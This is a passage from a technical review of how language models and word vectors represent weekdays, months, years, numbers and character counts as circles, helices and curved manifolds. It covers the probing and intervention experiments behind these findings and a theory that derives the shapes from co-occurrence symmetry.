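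The indices were less effective at identifying the circles. Engels and colleagues averaged each index over up to four planes per cluster and ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S(f) × (1 − M_ε(f)). Weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Under a second ranking rule they came 8th, 105th and 12th, so the rank of months depends heavily on the rule. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes, most clusters had a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4, which would make most of them reducible. The three circles stand out from most clusters, but so do several clusters that nobody has interpreted. Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral by hand, and say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable examples.

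The whole shape is closer to a cone than a circle. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured intensity, or how strongly the cluster was active on a token. The circle's radius grew with intensity, so each day occupies a line that runs outward from near the tip of the cone. This fits Olah's account of linearity, in which length represents intensity.

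The circle is also not perfectly regular or evenly filled. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured angles of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring weekday centroids in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The corners of a regular heptagon are all 51.4 degrees apart. Engels and colleagues themselves describe the days as clusters at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, although adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day's point towards its neighbour.

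### Calendar arithmetic

A circle suits calendar arithmetic. If each day is an angle, adding three days means turning 3/7 of the way around the circle, and Sunday leads back to Monday without any special rule. Researchers had already found small networks that worked this way after being trained only on addition that wraps around at a fixed number. These networks used the clock algorithm, which combines the sines and cosines of two angles to get the sine and cosine of their sum.

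To test whether language models use their circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts paired every starting day with offsets of one to seven days, and every starting month with offsets of one to twelve months.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
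| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but answers no better than chance, so a circle alone is not enough to do the arithmetic. Mistral's errors are also odd for a model that adds days by rotating around a circle. Adding seven days is a full turn and should leave the day unchanged, but Mistral got all seven of those problems wrong. Most of its 18 weekday errors, including three of those seven, were exactly one day short.

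The main experiments altered the activation at the day or month token and measured the effect on the answer. Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to their top five principal components. They then trained a circular probe, a linear map from those components to a plane, to send the activation for day number α as close as possible to (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), with 12 in place of 7 for months.

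To change Monday into Thursday, the researchers set the activation's position in the probe's plane to Thursday's ideal point on the circle. They calculated this point from Thursday's number, without copying anything from a prompt about Thursday. They replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts, so that it carried no information about the original day.

In early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the target day. It usually worked better than replacing the top five components and leaving the rest alone. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. Engels and colleagues stated in their conference slides that the circle is causal.

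The weekday probe alone is weak evidence for a circle, because a probe with five components can fit many arrangements of seven days. If all five components carried information about the day, a least-squares probe could reproduce on average 5/6 of the variance of a circle that visited the days in a random order. For twelve months, the share is only 5/11. A probe trained on a shuffled week would be a natural control, but the paper's baselines are other ways of replacing the activation.

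A second experiment largely resolves this objection. Engels and colleagues fitted a probe within the plane that the autoencoder had found in Mistral without labels. A linear map of a plane can turn, stretch or flip it, but cannot change the order of seven points on a circle. At layer 8, interventions with this probe gave the target answer an average lead of 2.01 over the original answer in the model's scores, compared with 2.58 for the ordinary probe. When the researchers reused both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the one fitted in the autoencoder's plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the ordinary one had almost no effect.

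They also placed the activation at points off the circle, using 100 angles and distances from the center ranging from zero to twice the radius. In layer 5 of Mistral, the highest-scoring answer depended mainly on the angle, so they concluded that the angle encodes the day.

These interventions show that later layers can read the day from its position in the plane, but not that the model adds by rotating around the circle. A model that used the seven positions only as labels, and looked up the answer for each combination of label and offset, would respond the same way. If it picked the label whose direction was closest to the activation's, it would also respond mainly to the angle.

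Engels and colleagues had one more reason to suspect rotation. When they used regression to remove everything that the starting day and the offset could explain separately at the last token, a very clear circle of answers appeared in layer 25 of Mistral. This circle had not been visible in the top principal components. They suggested that the model may compute the answer with the clock algorithm or a similar one. However, the model could represent its answers on a circle even if it computed them another way.

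### Adding in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) investigated how Llama 3.1 8B calculates with months. When asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving around the circle of months.

They first looked for where the model adds the offset to the starting value. For each quantity, such as the starting month, they trained a method to find a small subspace at the last token that they could swap between prompts with a predictable effect. For example, putting the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the answer December. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, swapping the starting value or the offset worked 93 to 99 per cent of the time across weekdays, months and hours. Just after that block, swapping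 the starting value worked much less well, but swapping the answer worked 85 to 98 per cent of the time. The model therefore combines its two inputs in layer 18.

Feucht and colleagues then searched for the circles with probes like those of Engels and colleagues. They found a circle at the token for the starting day or month in many successive layers. At the last token, where the model does the addition, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25.

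This absence is not conclusive, because the probes used only the top five principal components. The circle of answers in Mistral was also not visible in the top components until Engels and colleagues removed the contributions of the inputs.

Swaps between calendar questions and ordinary sums provide stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues copied the contents of the answer subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt. The model output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Across all month prompts, it output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases. Prompts with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both sums correspond to September and so are the same point on a circle of twelve months. A model that had only rotated around that circle could not distinguish them.

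The swap also worked in the other direction. Inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a month prompt tended to produce February, about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. For some questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the swap showed that it had correctly added to 30 and failed only to convert the sum into a month.

### Circles for numbers

The sum involves circles that represent numbers rather than weekdays or months. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found earlier, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, that models represent a number partly by its position on several circles. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, so 4, 14 and 24 share a point on it. The circle with period 2 represents whether the number is odd or even.

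Numbers can be added on each circle by adding their angles. With period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 6 is at 216. They add up to 504 degrees, which is equivalent to 144 degrees, the position of 4. With period 20, each unit is 18 degrees, so 8 is at 144 degrees and 6 is at 108, and they add up to 252 degrees, the position of 14. Together, the circles identify the sum as 14. None of the periods is 7, 12 or 24, the periods one would expect if the model added days, months or hours on their own circles.

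Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these number circles on plain addition only, then used them to change the model's answers to calendar questions. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and moving the points on all the relevant circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average for months, weekdays and hours, but the results on individual prompts were noisy, and the researchers had to place the points ten times as far from the centre as the model's own. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of the work, therefore calls its explanation "compelling, but incomplete" in a plain-language account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

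The researchers also traced most of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18. Each group of these neurons responds to sums with one period and writes to the circle with the same period. The table shows the model's accuracy when they set the outputs of these neurons to zero, and when they instead zeroed all the other neurons in the layer. For the calendar tasks, the offsets are at most one full cycle.

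| Task | Unaltered | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The same few neurons therefore matter for all four tasks. Without them, accuracy is still well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

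Llama's errors also fit this account. On month questions with offsets of up to two full cycles, it was always correct when the sum was at most 12, but only 55 per cent of the time when the answer wrapped into a new year. A rotation would treat both cases alike. But the wrapped questions also tend to have larger offsets, and Engels and colleagues, using a different prompt and the slightly older Llama 3 8B, found only one error in the 78 month problems that wrapped.

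The evidence is least consistent for weekdays. Swapping weekday sums into addition prompts gave numbers that were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Changing the number circles worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that these results are messy and that they do not understand how the model numbers the days. They are confident that the shared neurons take part in weekday questions, because removing those neurons halves the accuracy.

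### What remains of the causal claim

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they concern different stages of the computation. Engels and colleagues changed the day at its own token in early layers, while Feucht and colleagues studied the sum at the last token in layer 18. The model must identify the day or month in the question before it can add. The causal claim therefore still holds in a narrower form, that position on the early circle can give the model its starting day or month. For Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence is against the further claim that the model reaches the answer by moving around that circle. The later circle of answers appears after the sum, as the model converts it back into a day or month, and Feucht and colleagues leave open how that conversion works.

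They studied one model and only questions that count forward, so other models or other kinds of questions might still involve rotation. Both models whose circles Engels and colleagues altered, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, have the representations needed for base-ten addition. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports a separate circle for each decimal digit in these models, and altering these circles often changed the number as intended.

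The circle's shape matters little when the model uses it to identify a day. To convert August into 8, the model must distinguish August from the other eleven months, which it could do equally well if the months were at the corners of a simplex. The circle could exist for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, such as regularities in how people write about dates.

The interventions also suggest that the model stores the day in other places besides the circle. Replacing the top five principal components and leaving the rest untouched usually had less effect than setting the point on the circle and averaging out everything else. This is probably because the untouched part still contained information about the original day, as Engels and colleagues anticipated when they designed the experiment. Their experiments therefore show that the circle is sufficient to identify the day, but not that the model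 depends on it alone.

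## Numbers, years and letters on open curves

One of the circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 represented the years of the twentieth century. But years, like numbers, ages and the letters of the alphabet, are an ordinal category whose order has two ends, so 1999 does not lead back to 1900. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted the same activations in three dimensions instead of two, and the years followed an open curve that bent through all three. Even the loops of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B extended into the third principal component.

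Researchers usually find that ordinal categories lie along a bent curve rather than a straight line, which would be the simplest shape and would put 1950 halfway between 1900 and 2000. They have found such curves for letters and ages, and have steered models along both.

### Why the line bends

Each layer of a model starts by taking dot products between the activation and fixed vectors. If the values lie on a straight line, each dot product can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant along the line. It can't be higher for 1950 than for both 1900 and 1999, so no single dot product could detect the middle of the century.

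On a bent curve, a dot product can be highest for values in the middle of the order. Let z be a value's position in the order, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose the activation has coordinates z and z². The points then lie on a parabola, and their dot product with (1, −1) is z − z², which is highest at z = 1/2. Modell and colleagues make the same argument for higher powers. If the coordinates include every power of z up to p, a dot product can compute any polynomial of that degree, so the next layer can compute more functions of the value when the curve bends through more dimensions.

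Representing n values in fewer dimensions leaves more room for other concepts but limits which functions of those values a dot product can compute. The straight line and the simplex are the two extremes of this trade-off. A polynomial of degree at most n − 1 can match any list of n numbers at n distinct values of z. On a curve with coordinates z, z², and so on up to z^(n−1), a dot product computes such a polynomial without its constant term, so it can compute any function of the n values up to an added constant. The n points are therefore the corners of a simplex, even though they lie in order along a smooth curve.

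### Distances along the curve

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between each pair. The distance between two years could be the number of years separating them, and the distance between two dates could be the number of days, going the shorter way around the calendar. Their first hypothesis is that a continuous map φ sends each value to a different vector of length 1. The representation manifold is the set of all these vectors. It has the same topology as the set of values, so an interval becomes an open curve and a circle becomes a loop.

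Seven separate values become seven separate points, so any arrangement of the weekdays would satisfy the hypothesis unless the week is a continuum. The hypothesis predicts a curve only for categories with a continuous range of values, such as every moment from 1900 to 1999.

The second hypothesis is that cosine similarity falls with distance, at least for nearby values. For values z and z′ at a small distance d:

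cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d²), where g is a smooth function with g′(0) < 0.

This leads to a theorem about lengths. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For two values a tiny distance s apart, the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)s², so the distance between their vectors is about √(−2g′(0)) × s. Each short step along the manifold is thus a fixed multiple of the matching step between values, and adding up the steps gives:

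length of a path on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the matching path between values.

Shortest paths on the manifold therefore match shortest paths between the values, regardless of the rest of g. On a circle of radius 1, for example, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between two points, g′(0) is −1/2, and the factor is 1. The theorem does not extend to straight-line distances. If a curve folds back on itself, 1920 could be closer in a straight line to 1960 than to 1940.

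Modell and colleagues tested these ideas on the GPT-2 representations of years, and on representations of colour names and dates from an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into a single vector. To estimate lengths along each manifold, they linked every point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. The years were almost perfectly in order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between the year and the distance from 1900 along the curve.

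For dates, distance along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with distance on the calendar, but for colours the match was only weakly plausible. Years did not fit an evenly spaced timeline, because the curve stretched out towards the end of the century. They did fit a logarithmic scale of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, 1998 and 1999 are almost six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. The team adopted it only after the even scale had failed, so it is a plausible description of the curve but was not predicted in advance.

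Dates and colours fitted simple distances only after projection onto the first few principal components. The remaining components often had clear structure too, which the team attributes to similarities of meaning that a calendar or colour wheel does not capture.

### The number helix

Numbers have a more specific shape, for which Kantamneni and Tegmark give an explicit formula. They studied the whole numbers from 0 to 99 in three models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J, the first principal component rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99 and then jumped at 100. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, also showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base ten, and modelled the activation for the number a as

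h(a) = C B(a), where B(a) lists a itself and then cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The matrix C, fitted by regression, gives each of these nine coordinates a direction in activation space. With one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which circles while moving steadily forward. With four periods, the representation moves around four circles at different speeds as the number increases, while advancing along a single line.

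To test whether the models use this shape, the researchers took an addition prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's point for the right one. They measured how much the right answer's score rose. For comparison, they also inserted the whole original activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a degree-nine polynomial curve. The table shows the largest average rise in any layer of GPT-J, for addition and five other tasks.

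| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

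For addition, the helix preserves most of the effect of the whole activation. The polynomial does much worse, so an arbitrary smooth curve is not enough. The principal components do better than the helix on three of the other tasks, which suggests that numbers have structure that the formula leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also ran the control that the weekday experiments lacked, fitting a helix to the numbers in a random order, and found that it had no causal effect. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers in their correct order still worked on the other 20 per cent. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation impaired addition about as much as removing the whole activation, so GPT-J depends on those dimensions to add.

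The circles represent a number's digits, while the line represents its overall size. Adding with the line alone would require extremely precise activations. The researchers fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit, and tried to add numbers by summing their positions along it. For sums up to 100, the nearest number was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The circle with period 10 has only ten points to tell apart, so a small error rarely turns one digit into another.

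Circles alone are not enough either, because all four periods divide 100, which puts 14 and 114 at the same point on every circle. Something else, such as the line, has to separate them. This overlap could explain why Feucht and colleagues sometimes got 114 instead of 14 when they moved a calendar sum into an addition prompt. The line adds little in the table because the inputs are all below 100, and the circle with period 100 already distinguishes them.

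### Counting characters

In many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, lines have a maximum width. To predict where a line will break, a model must track how many characters the line already has, even though it reads tokens rather than characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150.

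The 150 centroids formed a twisting open curve, and six principal components captured 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. This shows that the curve advances steadily in some direction, but it can still bend in others, so the probe alone would not have revealed the twists.

Ten features from a sparse dictionary also traced the curve. Each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges were wider for higher counts. Usually two neighbouring features were active at once, and their relative strengths indicated a position between them. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

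The curvature lets the model fit many distinguishable positions into a few dimensions. On a straight line from the origin, 150 counts would need either very long vectors or very small gaps. Long vectors would not help much, because the model rescales activations to a standard length before using them. The table shows how much curvature helps by comparing ways to place 150 evenly spaced positions no further than 1 from the origin. This calculation is not in the paper. The third shape combines three circles of equal size, and the point goes around the first once, the second twice and the third three times.

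| Shape | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Three circles combined | 6 | 0.090 |
| Regular simplex | 149 | 1.42 |

With six dimensions, neighbouring counts are almost seven times as far apart as they are on the line. Circles that turn faster, like those for the last digit of a number, would separate neighbours further but bring some distant counts close together. The simplex separates neighbours much further still, but it takes 149 dimensions and makes neighbouring counts no more similar than distant ones. Haiku does not seem to need that much precision, since probes for the count were typically off by about five characters.

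Representing the counts in only a few dimensions has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As two counts move apart, their cosine similarity falls below zero, then rises above it again. Ideally, each count would be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, but that pattern needs about as many dimensions as there are counts. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the lowest-frequency waves, so the similarity overshoots zero. The same ringing appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the order and repelled the rest.

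Extra dimensions also help the model compare two quantities. Haiku represents the width of the previous line on a second curve. Some attention heads, the parts of an attention block that look back at earlier tokens, rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product then peaks when the line is almost full. If each quantity had only one dimension, the dot product would be a multiple of their product, which would keep growing with the count instead of peaking when the line is almost full.

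Two interventions confirm that Haiku uses the curve. Removing the curve's six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, replacing the average activation for 42 with that for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the replacement was confined to that subspace.

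### Orders without a clean curve

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The four ordinal tasks covered bracket nesting depth, Python indentation level, a cell's position in a table, and a number's order of magnitude. For each quantity, they calculated the centroids of its values and counted the principal components needed to capture 90 per cent of the variance. The results table lists rows and columns separately and shows the best score of a linear probe on unseen data.

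| Quantity | Values | Components needed | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 2–3, but 1 in middle layers of Qwen | 94–95% correct |
| Table row | 0–14 | 3–4 in Gemma, 1 in Qwen | 75–82% correct |
| Size of a number | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that a clean one-dimensional curve appears only where the value is available from the token itself, as they believe it is for brackets and columns. Rows and indentation require information from several positions, and number size requires interpreting the number. Number size is their best evidence that order alone does not guarantee a curve. Its centroids showed no clear progression. Among the 20 dictionary features that varied most with size in each Gemma layer they examined, none rose or fell steadily with it. This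 need not contradict the number helix, which describes numbers below 100 that are single tokens. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so no single token gives a number's size.

The explanation for the other cases is less convincing. An opening bracket looks the same at any depth, so the model can work out its depth only from the brackets before it. The probe for bracket depth got at least 99 per cent of its training examples right but little more than half of the new ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the centroids for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction, and only depth 0 stood apart. One outlying value is enough to make the first component dominate, even if the others are in no order. Qwen's rows and indentation don't fit the explanation either, since they too collapsed to one dimension.

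Because this test counts components, it would not identify a bent curve as one-dimensional. Haiku's character counts, for example, lie on a single curve that bends through six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues also found rippling curves in Haiku for table rows and columns. Gemma's indentation levels could lie on a bent curve too, but the number of components isn't enough to tell.

Bassi and Tomar also swapped the top three components between tokens with different values. This made the probes much less accurate, while swapping random directions usually changed almost nothing. The result is unsurprising, because they had chosen those components to separate the values. They did not test whether the swap changed the text the models produce.

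### Waves in principal components

Many of the curves in this field first appeared in plots of principal components, which produce arches and waves from almost any smoothly varying data. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) identified the problem in genetic maps, where peaks and troughs can look like traces of ancient migrations. If genetic similarity declines with distance, the principal components are sines and cosines even without such migrations. *Sines of expansion* (2008), a blog post about the paper, notes that the same patterns appear in greenish warblers.

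Neuroscientists have met the same problem. In *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that smooth signals, or copies of one signal shifted in time, yield oscillating principal components even if nothing oscillates. In a commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can have similar components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the example of neurons that all produce the same bump of activity at slightly different times. The bump spreads over several components that resemble waves.

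For an open order, the first two principal components are often close to cos u and cos 2u, where u runs from 0 to 180 degrees along the order. Since cos 2u = 2 cos² u − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, known as an arch or horseshoe. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* traces this shape to such waves in single-cell measurements of gene activity.

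A random walk produces an arch even though no smooth curve generated its points. Suppose there are 150 points in a space of thousands of dimensions, each reached from the last by a step in a random direction. The steps are nearly perpendicular, so the points are the corners of a simplex. Their first two principal components still form an arch, and the first six contain about 91 per cent of the variance, close to the 95 per cent for Haiku's character counts. The order in such a plot is real, because it reflects which points are close together, but the smoothness and the small number of dimensions may not be.

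The random walk would also pass the length test of Modell and colleagues, because the shortest route through neighbouring points grows in proportion to the number of steps. Their results for GPT-2 years, dates and colours therefore support an order and a scale of distances, but not a smooth curve. The evidence for the number helix and the character-count curve is stronger because interventions on them changed the models' answers, and the helix also predicted where numbers left out of the fit would lie.

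*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) provides better evidence about calendar years, using the titles of about 29,500 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Its method searches for smooth functions of the year that a linear probe can predict from the activation, rather than predicting only the year itself, and uses them to reconstruct the curve. In Llama 2 7B, these included functions that peaked in a particular decade, which a probe predicted for unseen titles with an R² of 0.34 to 0.44. If the years lay in order along a straight line, a linear probe could not produce a function that peaks in the 1980s and is low on both sides.

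Modell then added vectors from the curve to the activations for 1,400 titles and asked the model for the release year. In layers up to about 15, this often moved the answer towards the chosen year, although success varied by decade. The release years thus have a bent arrangement that affects the model's output. Its smoothness is less certain, because the method penalises functions that change direction sharply.

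## How word statistics produce a simplex or a circle

Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns a single fixed vector for each word, using only which other words tend to appear nearby. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that vectors of this kind place the months on a circle in calendar order, even though word2vec cannot do calendar arithmetic. They derived the circle using a formula based on how often pairs of months appear together in text. With different frequencies, the same formula gives a regular simplex, so the two shapes do not need separate explanations.

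### From word counts to coordinates

Let P(i) be the probability that a word drawn from the text is i, and P(i, j) the probability of drawing i and j together from the same short stretch of text. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P(i, j) would equal P(i) P(j). The normalised co-occurrence of the pair measures the departure from this:

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i) P(j))

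The co-occurrence score stays between −2 and 2. It is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they appear together three times as often.

Karkada had shown earlier, with other colleagues, that word2vec approximately looks for vectors whose dot products match the table M as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The solution uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If φ is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue λ, it supplies one coordinate for every word:

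coordinate of word i = φ(i) × √|λ|

A model with 1,000 dimensions keeps the 1,000 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If there are enough dimensions and no eigenvalue is negative, the Gram matrix of the twelve months is the 12 × 12 block of M whose rows and columns are the months, and this block determines their shape.

### Why a cycle gives circles

Suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on the gap between them, so that January and February appear together as often as November and December. Each row in the table of these counts is then the row above it shifted by one place. Such a table is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always sines and cosines.

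To see this, let n be the number of values in the cycle and s(m) the entry for a gap of m. Multiply the table by a wave whose entry for value j is cos(2πkj/n). Entry j of the result is

Σ s(m) cos(2πk(j + m)/n) = cos(2πkj/n) × Σ s(m) cos(2πkm/n), with m running over all n gaps.

The sine terms that would also appear cancel, because a gap of m forwards has the same entry as a gap of m backwards. The table has returned the same wave, multiplied by

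λ(k) = Σ s(m) cos(2πkm/n).

The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Each k therefore gives a plane, in which value j sits at

√(2λ(k)/n) × (cos(2πkj/n), sin(2πkj/n)).

For k = 1 the months go around a circle once a year, for k = 2 twice, and so on up to k = 5. Successive months are therefore 30 degrees apart on the first circle and 60 on the second. For k = 6 there is a single axis, which only separates odd months from even ones. The wave for k = 0 is constant, and subtracting the average of the twelve vectors removes it.

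In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between values. When there are many closely spaced values, the variance of wave k is then proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²k²), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls. Slow waves are therefore larger than fast ones, so the first two principal components show a circle. A third component adds a faster wave, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

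Karkada and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but an exponential fall-off makes every eigenvalue nonzero, so the twelve months span eleven dimensions and are the corners of a simplex. Putting the exponential into the formula for λ(k) also shows that the first plane, in which the months appear as a circle, holds at most 63 per cent of their variance, however large σ is. The circle produced by these statistics is therefore not flat.

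### Orders with two ends

Years do not form a cycle, so the table is no longer circulant, but for an exponential fall-off Karkada and colleagues could still find its eigenvectors exactly. Let x be the position of a year, scaled to run from −1 to 1, in the limit of many closely spaced years. The coordinates alternate between two kinds of wave:

- sin(κx), where tan κ = −σκ
- cos(κx) − sin(κ)/κ, where tan κ = κ/(1 + σ(1 + σ)κ²)

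Each condition has infinitely many solutions κ, and each solution gives one coordinate with variance proportional to 2σ/(1 + σ²κ²). The waves no longer fit a whole number of times into the range, so the curve stays open. Plotting any two coordinates against each other gives loops that the theory predicts, and vectors trained on Wikipedia followed these loops closely for the years from 1700 to 2020. The main departures were kinks at the two world wars, caused by the unusually large number of articles about them.

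These are much the same waves that principal components produce from any data whose similarity declines with distance, but here the decline comes from measured word counts. The exponential has a sharp peak at a gap of zero, which violates the assumption behind the length theorem of Modell and colleagues that similarity is a smooth function of the squared gap. If two years separated by a gap d have similarity exp(−d/σ), the squared distance between their vectors is 2(1 − exp(−d/σ)), which is close to 2d/σ for small d. Squared distance that grows in proportion to the gap is characteristic of a random walk, so the complete curve would be jagged at every scale. It looks smooth only because a plot, or a model with limited dimensions, drops the fast waves.

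### How well the theory fits

The theorems concern word vectors rather than language models, so Karkada and colleagues compared their predicted shapes with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They used prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took the activation at the last token. As predicted, the months formed a circle, the years formed an open curve, and the Gram matrices had bands. They judged the match largely by looking at the plots. One clear mismatch was that 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations although they are a century apart, because Gemma processes years digit by digit.

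The word "May" distorts the circle of months in word vectors because it is usually a verb. Karkada and colleagues therefore left it out when they computed the principal components. In Gemma, May was also out of place when the prompt was just the month's name, but not with the longer prompt.

The theory predicts relative sizes better than absolute ones. The simplest form of the proof assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative. As a result, the predicted radii are usually off by a common factor.

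In one test, Karkada and colleagues removed the evidence that the circle seems to depend on. They set every month–month entry of the table to zero, as if months co-occurred only as often as chance predicts, and then trained 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Surprisingly, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the erased values.

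Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near December than near August, and "beach" more often near August. If thousands of words vary with the season, the seasonal wave becomes one of the largest patterns in the table, because its eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The months contribute only 144 entries, so deleting them hardly changes the pattern. As few as ten strongly seasonal words put the months back in order, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen*, which have no season, did not.

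Much of the vocabulary therefore contributes to the circle, which may explain why such different models have it. This is also consistent with the finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama adds months in base ten, because a model could learn the circle from seasonal patterns in its training text without ever using it to add.

### Chords and stars

Shifting every month by one place is a symmetry of the calendar, and other categories have other symmetries. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to any symmetry group, meaning a set of moves that one can combine and undo. If the moves leave the co-occurrence table unchanged, the words' coordinates are entries of the group's irreducible representations. These are the simplest matrices that can represent the moves, and all other representations are built from them. For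 shifts around a cycle, the entries are sines and cosines, as in the earlier result.

They measured how closely the months follow this symmetry in 17 million words of Wikipedia. Replacing each entry in the table with the average for its gap explained 87 per cent of the variation. In the first four components, the predicted and actual positions of a month had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the names. Perfect symmetry would make the two eigenvalues for each circle equal, but they were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. The second circle holds 44 per cent as much variance as the first, so the months are far from lying in a single plane.

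The other two cases test symmetries that nobody had used for this purpose. The 24 major and minor chords can be moved up or down in pitch, or turned upside down so that major becomes minor. In 371 Bach chorales, these moves together left the co-occurrence table nearly unchanged (R² of 0.82), and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords preserved it nearly as well. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles of twelve chords each. The vectors matched this prediction with a mean cosine of 0.98, and the order around the circles was the circle of fifths from music theory. The same arrangement appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chords, with a cosine of 0.91.

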